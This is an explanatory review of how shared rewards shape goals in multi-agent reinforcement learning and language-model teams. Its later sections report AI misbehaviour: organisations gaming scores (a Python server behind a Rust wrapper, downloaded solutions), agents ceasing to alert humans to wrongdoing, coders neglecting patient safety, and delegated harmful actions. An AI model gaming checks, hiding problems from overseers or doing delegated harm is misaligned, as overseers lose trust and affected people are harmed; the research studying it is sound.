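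Each agent had its own internal reward, a list of 13 numbers that set how much it gained from events such as capturing a flag. Reinforcement learning trained the agent on this reward, while a slower process changed the lists. From time to time, the process estimated how often a team of copies of one agent would beat a team of copies of another. If one agent clearly lost this comparison, the process replaced its network and list with the winner's, sometimes raising or lowering a number by 20%.

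This is close to selection between clonal groups, since an agent survives if copies of it would make a good team. The comparison between teams of copies was only an estimate, however, because the agents played their training matches in mixed teams.

Pairs of trained agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than pairs of humans, on maps that neither had seen before. Two professional games testers who practised against one pair of agents for twelve hours still won only 25% of games. The agents also learned about their teammates. Jaderberg and colleagues found an artificial neuron that was active only when the agent's teammate was holding the flag.

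One reason to assign the goal to the team is that winning explains why the agents had the internal rewards they did. But each agent learned from its own reward, and it kept playing well with teammates it had never met, including humans. The agents had trained with many different partners, so their skill didn't depend on one team. We can therefore predict what an agent does in a new team by assuming that it pursues captures, or wins. Selection on team results produced members that seem to have the team's goal themselves.

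Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) used two levels of selection at once in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*. Their agents played two games in groups of five. In Cleanup, players earn a point for each apple they collect, but apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a river, which earns no points. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if the players pick too many.

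Each agent had two networks. The policy network chose actions, and a small reward network added an internal reward that depended on how well each player was doing. In one condition, all five players in a game shared one reward network, and evolution scored that network by the group's total return but still scored each policy network by its own player's return.

| Reward network | How players met | Cleanup | Harvest |
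| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | At random | Total return near 0 | Total return about 400 |
| Each player has its own | At random | No better | Moderately better |
| Each player has its own | Cooperators play together | Very high | Very high |
| Five players share one, scored on the group's return | At random | As high as with cooperators matched | As high as with cooperators matched |

Wang and colleagues found that separate reward networks tended to evolve selfishly when players met at random. Muir's hens lived with relatives, so helpful behaviour could benefit others that shared it. Matching cooperators with one another has a similar effect, but the shared reward network made this matching unnecessary.

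Selection on the group's return produced a motive that selection on individual returns did not. This seems to favour the group as the bearer of the goal, but the motive worked inside each player. In Cleanup, the evolved network seems to have made other players' rewards rewarding. In Bacharach's terms, such players are team benefactors, not team reasoners. The experiment also changed both the sharing of the network and the level at which evolution scored it, so either change could have caused the improvement. Wang and colleagues point out that this is not a standard case of multi-level selection, because policies keep moving from one reward network to another.

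### How widely to share the reward

Engineers can also adjust how much of the reward members share. OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play the five-a-side video game Dota 2, had a setting called team spirit. At 0, each player receives only its own reward, and at 1, each receives the team's average. If one player earns 10 and the rest earn nothing, a setting of 0.3 gives that player 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 and each of the others 0.6. At a setting of 1, all five get 2. The total is 10 either way, so the setting changes only how the reward is divided.

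*A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) explains that the engineers kept team spirit low early in training, which made the updates less noisy and helped the players learn basic skills. They raised it later to favour the team's success. The finished system beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), it then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, counting as wins the games that the humans abandoned. Without those games, the rate is 99.0%.

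During training, the system began to concentrate resources on its strongest players, as human teams do. This makes sense as a strategy of the whole team, since the weaker players give up resources. It makes equal sense for five members that each want the team to win, because once the reward is fully shared, a player loses no reward by leaving gold to a stronger teammate. The public games against thousands of unfamiliar opponents are good evidence that the team kept pursuing wins as circumstances changed. But its players always had the same teammates, so those games can't show whether a single player would pursue wins in another team.

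In *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) varied how many learners shared a reward. In one experiment, 30 learners met in pairs and played a prisoner's dilemma, in which a player who cooperates loses 1 and its partner gains b. Teammates shared their rewards equally, and each learner could see its partner's team.

Cooperating with a teammate therefore adds (b − 1)/2 to each player's share, while cooperating with an outsider simply costs 1. If a learner has to choose before it knows whom it will meet, cooperating pays only when the chance v of meeting a teammate satisfies

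v(b − 1)/2 ≥ (1 − v) × 1, or v ≥ 2/(b + 1)

With five teams of six, v was 20%. When b was 2, the threshold was 67%, and the learners cooperated with teammates, who shared their reward, but not with outsiders, as one would expect if the team were the unit with the interest. When b was 5, the threshold was 33%, still above v, yet the learners also came to cooperate with outsiders. Neither the team's immediate interest nor the member's predicts this.

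Radke and colleagues also divided six learners into teams of different sizes in Cleanup, with eight runs for each arrangement. Two teams of three and three teams of two both collected more apples in total than one team of six. Each learner in the single team received the average reward of all six, which was also what the experimenters measured, yet the single team did worse on it. The single team usually settled on four cleaners and two pickers, whereas the smaller teams together usually settled on two cleaners and four pickers.

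With three teams of two, this division of labour required one team to pick apples while the other two supplied the cleaners. The free rider was then a whole team, whose members each benefited from the other's apples without having to clean. People who locate goals in teams can fairly say that this team acted towards the others much as a selfish individual does, but two members that each maximize their shared reward would behave the same way.

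Radke and colleagues later measured the effect of team size more closely. They first used a larger version of their tiny world, with four places, where learners sometimes ended up in the wrong place by chance. A learner on its own reached 25.2% of the best possible reward, and a team of two reached 66.5%. Larger teams gained less and less from each extra member.

When researchers varied the size of a single team playing Cleanup, teams of two and four did best. In a team of four, two members cleaned different parts of the river while the other two picked apples. In a team of six, three members specialized in cleaning, but two of them tended to clean the same stretch. Members of larger teams also behaved more randomly. A common reward can therefore produce the division of labour that Michod thought necessary for a new individual, but this becomes less likely as the team grows.

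### Swapping partners

Two agents that have each learned to pursue a high score in the same game should be able to pursue it together, but they may fail if each has learned only the habits of its own team. Researchers can test this with cross-play, which means training several teams separately on the same reward and then swapping members.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) begins with a simple game. Two players each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, they score 1 point for any of the first nine and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents trained together settle on one of the nine and score 1. But each pair settles on a lever independently, so agents from different pairs match only about one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. Two strangers would do better to choose the tenth lever, because it is the only one they can both tell apart from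 the others.

Hu and colleagues then tested agents on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Players use a limited supply of hints about colour or number to help each other play cards in the right order, and the best possible score is 25. For each training method, they trained twelve agents with different network designs and random starting points, and paired them with one another. One method added a second task, predicting whether a card was playable.

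| Training method | Score with own partner | Score with agents trained separately by the same method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Standard with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Standard with the card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Standard with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Under the standard method, agents that scored almost 24 with their own partners scored 2.52 with one another, because they had developed private codes. For example, one agent hinted a particular colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, but another agent took the same hint to mean that it should play its second card.

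Other-Play removes many of these codes by randomly relabelling the colours differently for each agent during training, so what one agent sees as blue may be red to its partner. A code that depends on a particular colour then stops working, and the agents have to learn something that works under any relabelling.

If we say that a standard pair pursues a high score, we correctly predict that it will do well with newly shuffled cards. If we say the same of one member, we wrongly predict that it will do well with a capable but unfamiliar partner. This is a strong argument that the pair is the better candidate for the bearer of the goal, and each member looks more like half of a mechanism.

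One reply is that failing to coordinate doesn't prove that a member lacks the goal. A driver from a country where people drive on the left may cause an accident abroad because they are wrong about which side others will drive on, and still want to arrive safely. But we would expect that driver to notice the oncoming cars and change sides. The standard agents had memory, so they could in principle have noticed that a partner was misreading their hints, but nothing in their training had taught them to adjust. The members therefore don't meet the demanding reading of having a goal, which requires adapting when circumstances change.

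The Other-Play results suggest the opposite. When an agent does nearly as well with strangers as with its own partner (22.07 against 24.06), we can attribute the goal to the agent itself. The reward was the same in both cases, but training let the agents assume different things about their partners. Similarly, Jaderberg and colleagues' agents became good teammates by playing with many others.

Standard training doesn't always fail this badly. For a trial with people, Hu and colleagues chose a standard agent of a design that scored 20.99 when separately trained agents of that design played together. Even so, 20 members of a board-game club averaged only 9.15 with it, compared with 15.75 with the Other-Play agent. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and did worse on three.

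Other-Play does not remove every private convention either. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player Hanabi, Other-Play agents scored 23.98 with their own partners but 17.36 in teams of three separately trained agents. They scored 12.18 alongside a bot trained to imitate human players.

Separately trained agents in these tests usually come from the same code, so they may not really be strangers. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* using Yokai, another cooperative game. They trained 176 Other-Play agents with 22 versions of the code and kept the 11 versions that did well enough with their own partners. Agents from different versions averaged 4.85 together, and separately trained agents from the same version averaged 4.89, a difference well within the margin of error. So what Other-Play agents learn seems to carry over between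 teams that different engineers might train. Wolski and colleagues tested only one game and one training algorithm, and they still describe standard methods as typically producing arbitrary conventions that fail with unfamiliar partners.

### Lazy roles in language models

Lazy agents have also appeared in teams of language models. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied ReMA, a system in which two agents take turns on a mathematics problem. One plans and checks progress, and the other carries out the steps. The agents share weights and differ only in their instructions, and training rewards them only for the final answer.

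Zhang and colleagues measured each agent's contribution by blocking the model's attention to that agent's message and checking how much the prediction of the next message changed. A small change means the message had little influence. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. As training went on, the agent that carried out the steps lost almost all of its influence, and it often returned blank messages or repeated the plan.

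The trained system solved 74.4% of a standard set of 500 problems, down from 75.0% before training. The drop is only three problems, but training should have produced a clear improvement. Telling the agents not to give trivial replies raised the score to 75.6%.

Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training formula, which divides each attempt's update by the number of turns so that long conversations don't count for more than short ones. If a two-turn conversation and a four-turn conversation both reach the right answer, each turn counts for 1/2 in the first and 1/4 in the second. Training then strengthens the shorter conversation more, unless the update for a turn in the longer one is at least twice as large before the division. Early in training, conversations with a lazy agent were consistently shorter, so the formula favoured them although they earned the same reward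 as the others.

This is hard to describe as one member exploiting another. The same weights produce both agents' messages, so the idle agent can't save effort or gain reward at the busy one's expense. People who attribute the goal to the team can say the system still works towards correct answers and uses one role more than the other. But if one role does nearly all the work, there is hardly a team left to have the goal. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as a collapse into an ineffective single agent.

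Removing the division by turns reduced the laziness but didn't end it, so the formula only partly explains it. Zhang and colleagues also gave each message credit for its influence on the next one, and rewarded the second agent for discarding its earlier work when this helped. With all three changes, the score rose to 78.4%. Using a model with seven billion weights, the improved team averaged 58.4% across seven sets of problems, compared with 52.0% for ReMA and 55.1% for a single agent trained alone. The team no longer learned only from a common reward, since its two roles received different credit for the same answer.

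## Language-model teams trained on one shared reward

ReMA paired two copies of one model, and one of them ended up doing almost nothing. The company General Reasoning has since trained much larger teams on a common reward, and its results are the closest existing test of how such training affects language models' goals. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes the training and examines how copies of the model behave in situations the training did not cover.

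### One reward for up to nine agents

A chief agent, called the CEO, receives a task, writes a plan and hires up to eight specialists, giving each a role such as data engineer. All of them run the same network of 120 billion weights, so they differ only in their instructions and in what they have read and done since the task began. They share files and a message board, and any agent can read a teammate's full record, including its reasoning. This organisation comes much closer to List's conditions for a group agent than two robots that can't communicate. But the designers, not the reward, supplied the planning stage and the message board.

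An organisation's reward is the sum of everything its agents earn before a time limit. The algorithm runs 16 organisations on the same task and compares their totals. If the average total is 5 and the standard deviation is 2, an organisation that earns 7 gets a signal of (7 − 5)/2 = +1. The algorithm applies this signal to every token (a word or piece of a word) that the organisation's agents wrote, so a specialist who spent the whole run on a dead end gets the same +1 as the one who solved the problem. Apart from small penalties for faulty tool calls, the algorithm does not assign credit to individual agents. Zarov and colleagues compare the shared weights to a gene pool, because training reinforces successful roles along with the actions of the agents that fill them. Since the agents share the same weights, the biological equivalent would be a clonal group.

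Two other features of the training push agents towards teamwork. The time limit, which rose from two hours to just over five, makes it worthwhile to do several things at once. Organisations also lose reward for each specialist they could have hired but didn't.

Training lasted 200 steps and drew on 147 kinds of task, including rebuilding software and trading in simulated markets. Average scores on 16 benchmarks not used in training rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. The finished model did better with eight specialists than alone on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, and by an average of 3.6 percentage points across all 16. However, a single agent that had to write as many tokens as this organisation recovered about four fifths of the gain on the benchmarks where the organisation was ahead. The organisation's main advantage was speed, since it reached similar scores in about a third of the time.

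### Help, review and hierarchy

Zarov and colleagues also tracked how the organisations worked as training went on.

| What they counted | Early in training | Late in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate | 10% | nearly 60% |
| Runs in which somebody reviewed a teammate's work | 40% | 67% |
| Hires for reviewing roles | 13% | 26% |
| Hires as lead engineer, in software-building tasks | about 1% | 11% |
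| Opening plans that divided the coding by component | 71% | 36% |
| Opening plans with one main builder, supported by testers and reviewers | 22% | 49% |

Some of this could reflect longer runs, which grew from 1.3 to 2.5 hours on average and gave agents more time to offer help. If offers had kept coming at the early rate, the share of runs with at least one would have risen from 10% to only about 18%, so the agents clearly became more inclined to help. By the same calculation, longer runs alone would have raised the share with a review from 40% to about 63%, which is most of the observed rise. There is better evidence of a change in reviewing: reviewers made up twice as large a share of hires, and organisations used about three times as many tokens per hour on reviews.

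The lead engineers formed a layer of hierarchy that the designers had not built in. Specialists read the lead's record 15 times as often as another teammate's. The lead usually wrote the main version of the program, and the others tested or extended it.

In one mathematics task, a critic found a counterexample to a step in one agent's proof, so the team submitted a different agent's proof and got full marks. The agent whose proof was dropped lost nothing, since every agent received the same reward. We would expect a team with a single goal to behave this way, but nine agents that each wanted the highest total would also help and check one another. This behavior therefore fits both the view that the team has the goal and the view that its members do.

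Organisations also raised their scores in ways the engineers hadn't intended. One had to write a database server in the programming language Rust, but it submitted a Rust program that only started a server written in Python. In another environment, agents could find the solution in the project's saved history. After the engineers removed it, 24 of 66 runs in one audit downloaded the solution from the internet instead. Those runs scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

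Finding a new route when the old one closes is the kind of flexibility that the demanding reading of having a goal requires. The goal here would be the score, though, not the task the engineers intended. The evidence is also weaker than it looks. The model was still learning, and a fifth of the training runs had only one agent, so a single agent could have found the same shortcut.

### Games in which each agent had its own payoff

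Zarov and colleagues had copies of the model, saved at different points in training, play games it had not been trained on. One was a public goods game, a prisoner's dilemma for several players in which each decides how much of their own money to put into a pot that benefits everybody.

The copies gave 49% of their money at training step 50, 81% at step 100 and 31% at step 150. Over the last 15 steps they gave between 50% and 53%, about the same as at step 50, so there was no lasting trend. When the game let players punish one another, they gave between 94% and 97% throughout.

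In a stag hunt, which resembles Hi-Lo except that the worse option is safe, the agents shifted only toward the safe option. Eight agents chose between stag, which paid only if at least six chose it, and hare, which always paid 4. The share choosing stag fell from 98% to 56%, and the average number of rounds in which groups succeeded fell from 2.97 out of three to 1.47. Judging by their reasoning, the agents didn't become more selfish. At step 50, 30% of them used self-interested language, compared with 18% to 25% near the end. Instead, nearly all of them came to mention the safety of the guaranteed payoff.

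If each agent had independently chosen stag 56% of the time, at least six of the eight would have done so in only about 24% of rounds. The actual rate was 49%, so agents in the same group tended to lean the same way, some groups towards stag and others towards hare. Late in training, one agent noted that only four had chosen stag in the previous round and chose hare because six seemed out of reach. A player that takes the others' behaviour as given chooses this way, though a team reasoner who doubted its teammates might have chosen hare too. All eight agents had the same weights and would have gained by choosing stag together, but this was not enough to make them reliably choose it together.

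Other games gave mixed results:

- **Two rival teams.** Agents spent 56% of their tokens on harming the other team at step 50 and about 2% by steps 150 to 165, though this crept back to between 10% and 12%. The share they kept for themselves rose from 20% to about half. They never gave more than 1% to a pool that would have helped both teams.
- **A shared fishery.** Agents asked for close to the sustainable catch throughout, and the stock never collapsed.
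- **A crew running out of air.** Two of the eight had to leave so that the others could live. Enough agents left in all 270 runs up to step 190. At step 200, two of 30 crews drew lots, most of the agents drawn declined to go, and the air ran out.

The model cooperated when someone enforced cooperation or when cooperating was advantageous within the game, and it cooperated less when it had to trust others. Zarov and colleagues conclude that it became neither simply selfish nor simply devoted to the group.

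### Telling people outside the team

In three further scenarios, agents had a harmful option and a way to alert a human. In the first, agents could take control from a committee of people. In the second, a company asked engineers to sign a false safety report about a product that could catch fire. In the third, other agents pressed them to join a cyberattack that would get them credit for a task they couldn't solve.

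| Scenario | Harmful act | Reporting at step 50 | Lowest level of reporting | Reporting at step 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taking control | None of 2,400 agents did it | Every run | 7% of runs or fewer, from step 100 on | 7% of runs or fewer |
| False safety report | At least 99% refused to sign | 68% of engineers | 36% to 38%, at steps 165 to 170 | 53% |
| Cyberattack | No agent joined | 77% of runs | 0% to 3%, from step 150 on | 0% |

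Reporting fell and stayed low in two scenarios. In the third, it had risen back to 68% by step 190, and the overall change from step 50 to step 200 was not statistically significant. Refusal hardly changed, although nothing in training rewarded it.

The agents mostly still saw the problem. In the cyberattack scenario, at least one agent considered alerting the evaluators in at least 97% of runs up to step 180, but in only 70% at step 200. The last three checkpoints in that scenario aren't fully comparable with the rest, because a different version of the model played the agents who urged the attack.

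Zarov and colleagues call this pattern insularity. They suggest that agents stopped contacting outsiders because training never rewarded them for it, but say their experiments don't isolate the cause. They also cite earlier work in which single agents reported wrongdoing less often when their tasks were more complex. A single agent trained on the same tasks might therefore have become just as insular, but they didn't have the computing power to train one for comparison.

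The missing comparison limits the other results too. The designers imposed a chief and penalized small teams, so some of the organisational habits may come from those choices. Others may come from the human writing the model learned from before reinforcement learning. All the results come from one training run. The games and reporting tests began at step 50, so there is no measurement of how the model behaved before it trained on any common reward.

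### What each view would have predicted

If the team has the goal, we would expect agents to divide the work, check it and help one another, on new tasks as well as familiar ones, and they did. Defenders of this view can say that the games are irrelevant because the players weren't an organisation working for one reward. This reply is fair for the public goods game but weaker for the stag hunt, where everybody did best if the group acted together, so a single agent choosing for all eight would have picked stag every time.

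The game results better fit the view that each member has the goal. If agents cooperate because the common reward makes their payoffs identical, cooperation should weaken when payoffs differ and return when punishment makes giving worthwhile. The agents' behavior at late checkpoints fits this well, as does their caution in the stag hunt. But this view doesn't explain why agents gave 81% at step 100, or why crew members kept volunteering to die.

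Behaviour outside training drifted, as we would expect on the view that the reward fixes no goal. Giving rose and then collapsed while the rule for dividing the reward stayed the same. But almost any pattern outside training would fit this view, so the drift is weaker evidence for it. The mix of tasks and the time limit also changed during training, which may have caused some of the drift.

### Common reward and individual reward compared

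In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) ran the comparisons that Avalon-M1 lacks, on a smaller scale. They trained teams of four copies of a small model, with no chief and no assigned roles. For comparison, they also trained teams whose members each had their own reward, and agents that worked alone.

In one task, each agent gets a private number, and the team succeeds if any member submits the full list in order. A successful team receives 1 minus a penalty of up to 0.25, proportional to the share of its token allowance it used. Teams trained on this common reward succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 13% for teams whose members were each rewarded for their own list. An agent gains nothing for itself by sending its number, and under individual rewards many agents stopped sending it. Under the common reward, members of about 80% of teams learned to broadcast their numbers once each.

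In a second task, agents searched a branching maze for an exit that any of them could reach alone. Individual rewards worked about as well as the common reward there, because an agent can use a teammate's report to find the exit itself. The common reward therefore mattered where members would otherwise have had conflicting interests, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

The teams trained on the common reward also kept much of their skill in a larger group. With eight agents, they solved more than twenty times as many problems as teams trained to imitate successful runs, though every method struggled with sixteen. That difficulty needn't mean that the agents' goal had changed. With four agents, at least one has to receive three numbers, and if each number arrives safely 95% of the time, a given agent has an 86% chance of getting all three. With sixteen agents, it has to receive fifteen, and the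 chance drops to 46%.

The success with eight agents doesn't prove that each member was pursuing a complete list, either, because a habit of broadcasting one's number at the start would work in a team of any size. One could check this by telling an agent that its teammates already have its number and seeing whether it saves tokens by staying silent. Jha and colleagues trained only one team per condition, so their results may differ if the experiment is repeated.

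*TeamGym* (2026) reports a similar effect on problems from law, finance, medicine and software. Across eight language models, the average success rate was 22.9 percentage points lower when the key information was split among different agents than when one model held all of it. Training that scored only the team's final decision improved those decisions and changed who spoke and what they shared.

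Some teams do not improve when trained on a common reward. In *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, He, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained teams to find contradictions across a large set of documents. The teams' reward was F1, which combines precision, the share of reported contradictions that are real, and recall, the share of real contradictions that the team reports. The table gives percentages after 40 training steps. Shapley credit rewards each member for what it adds to the score, averaged over every order in which the members could have joined.

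| Training | Precision, four agents | Recall, four agents | F1, four agents | F1, eight agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 33.3 | 6.2 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Common reward | 15.3 | 8.3 | 10.9 | 15.8 |
| Mostly Shapley credit | 58.4 | 9.2 | 15.9 | 20.1 |

The common reward halved the four-agent team's precision, but this doesn't show that the team failed to pursue its goal, because reporting doubtful contradictions served the reward. He and colleagues prove that one more claim raises the expected F1 whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 10.5%, any claim with more than about a 5% chance of being right is worth making. The eight-agent team is a clearer failure, because it became worse at what its reward measured. A common reward can therefore leave even the team's training score unimproved when members can't tell whose claims earned the reward.

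### Teams that share a task but not a reward

A team can also share a task without having trained on a common reward. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to single agents and to teams of one project manager and eight coders. All the agents in a team ran the same model, one of five Claude models that Anthropic had trained to behave safely as single agents.

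In one job, the teams had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and sending one home costs $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 27 of them costs at least (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500)/100 = $1,445 per patient. No program could meet both targets, so the one a team wrote showed which target its makers had put first. The other job was a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation but attract more views than honest articles could.

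The table shows how many percentage points worse the teams did than single agents on the safety target.

| Model | Sepsis cases caught | Recommended articles free of misinformation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on one job and the smallest on the other. So how a model behaves alone is a poor guide to what a team of its copies will do.

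Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from studies of bystanders, who are less likely to help in an emergency when other people are present. Coders in a team tended to stick to their own part of the program. They were less likely to test the whole program on real data, and when somebody noticed that it was missing sick patients, they were less likely to fix it. Some said a teammate should deal with it, and others argued it didn't need fixing.

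To measure how much diffusion of responsibility mattered, the researchers had another model read the transcripts and record whether anybody had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. Across all five models, single agents caught 24.1 points more sepsis cases than teams. Among runs that were alike in these three behaviours, the difference was 3.9 points. For the recommender, the gap shrank less, from 12.4 points to 10.4, so diffusion of responsibility explains little of it. The researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them, so even the sepsis result doesn't prove causation.

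They also tried several changes to the teams. The next table gives the average gain over an unmodified team, in percentage points.

| Change | Sepsis | Recommender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| A safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| A written safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| A safety lead and a specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| A single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

One of the eight coders was the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. Naming a lead closed the sepsis gap on average but did little for the recommender. Combining the lead with a written specification worked most reliably. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole program's safety did not reliably help, nor did having agents review one another's work.

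This result counts against the view that a goal belongs to a team because every member has been told to pursue it. Making all eight coders equally responsible did less than giving one of them both the responsibility and the power to act. When there was a lead, we could predict the team's behaviour better by asking who had the job than by attributing the safety goal to the whole team. However, Srinivasan and colleagues instructed the coders but did not train them. Training on a common reward that counted missed patients might still have taught every coder to check the whole program.

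*Delegated Misalignment* (2026) found a related problem when one agent hands work to another. Across six leading models, the agents took harmful actions at rates of up to 65% on tasks that the same model mostly refused when asked directly. The delegating agent acted as if handing over the work ended its responsibility, and the receiving agent followed instructions it would have refused on its own. Avalon-M1's agents refused harmful acts in nearly every run, but they faced different requests and could discuss them on an open message board. The contrast is therefore weak evidence that training on a common reward protects a team against this problem.
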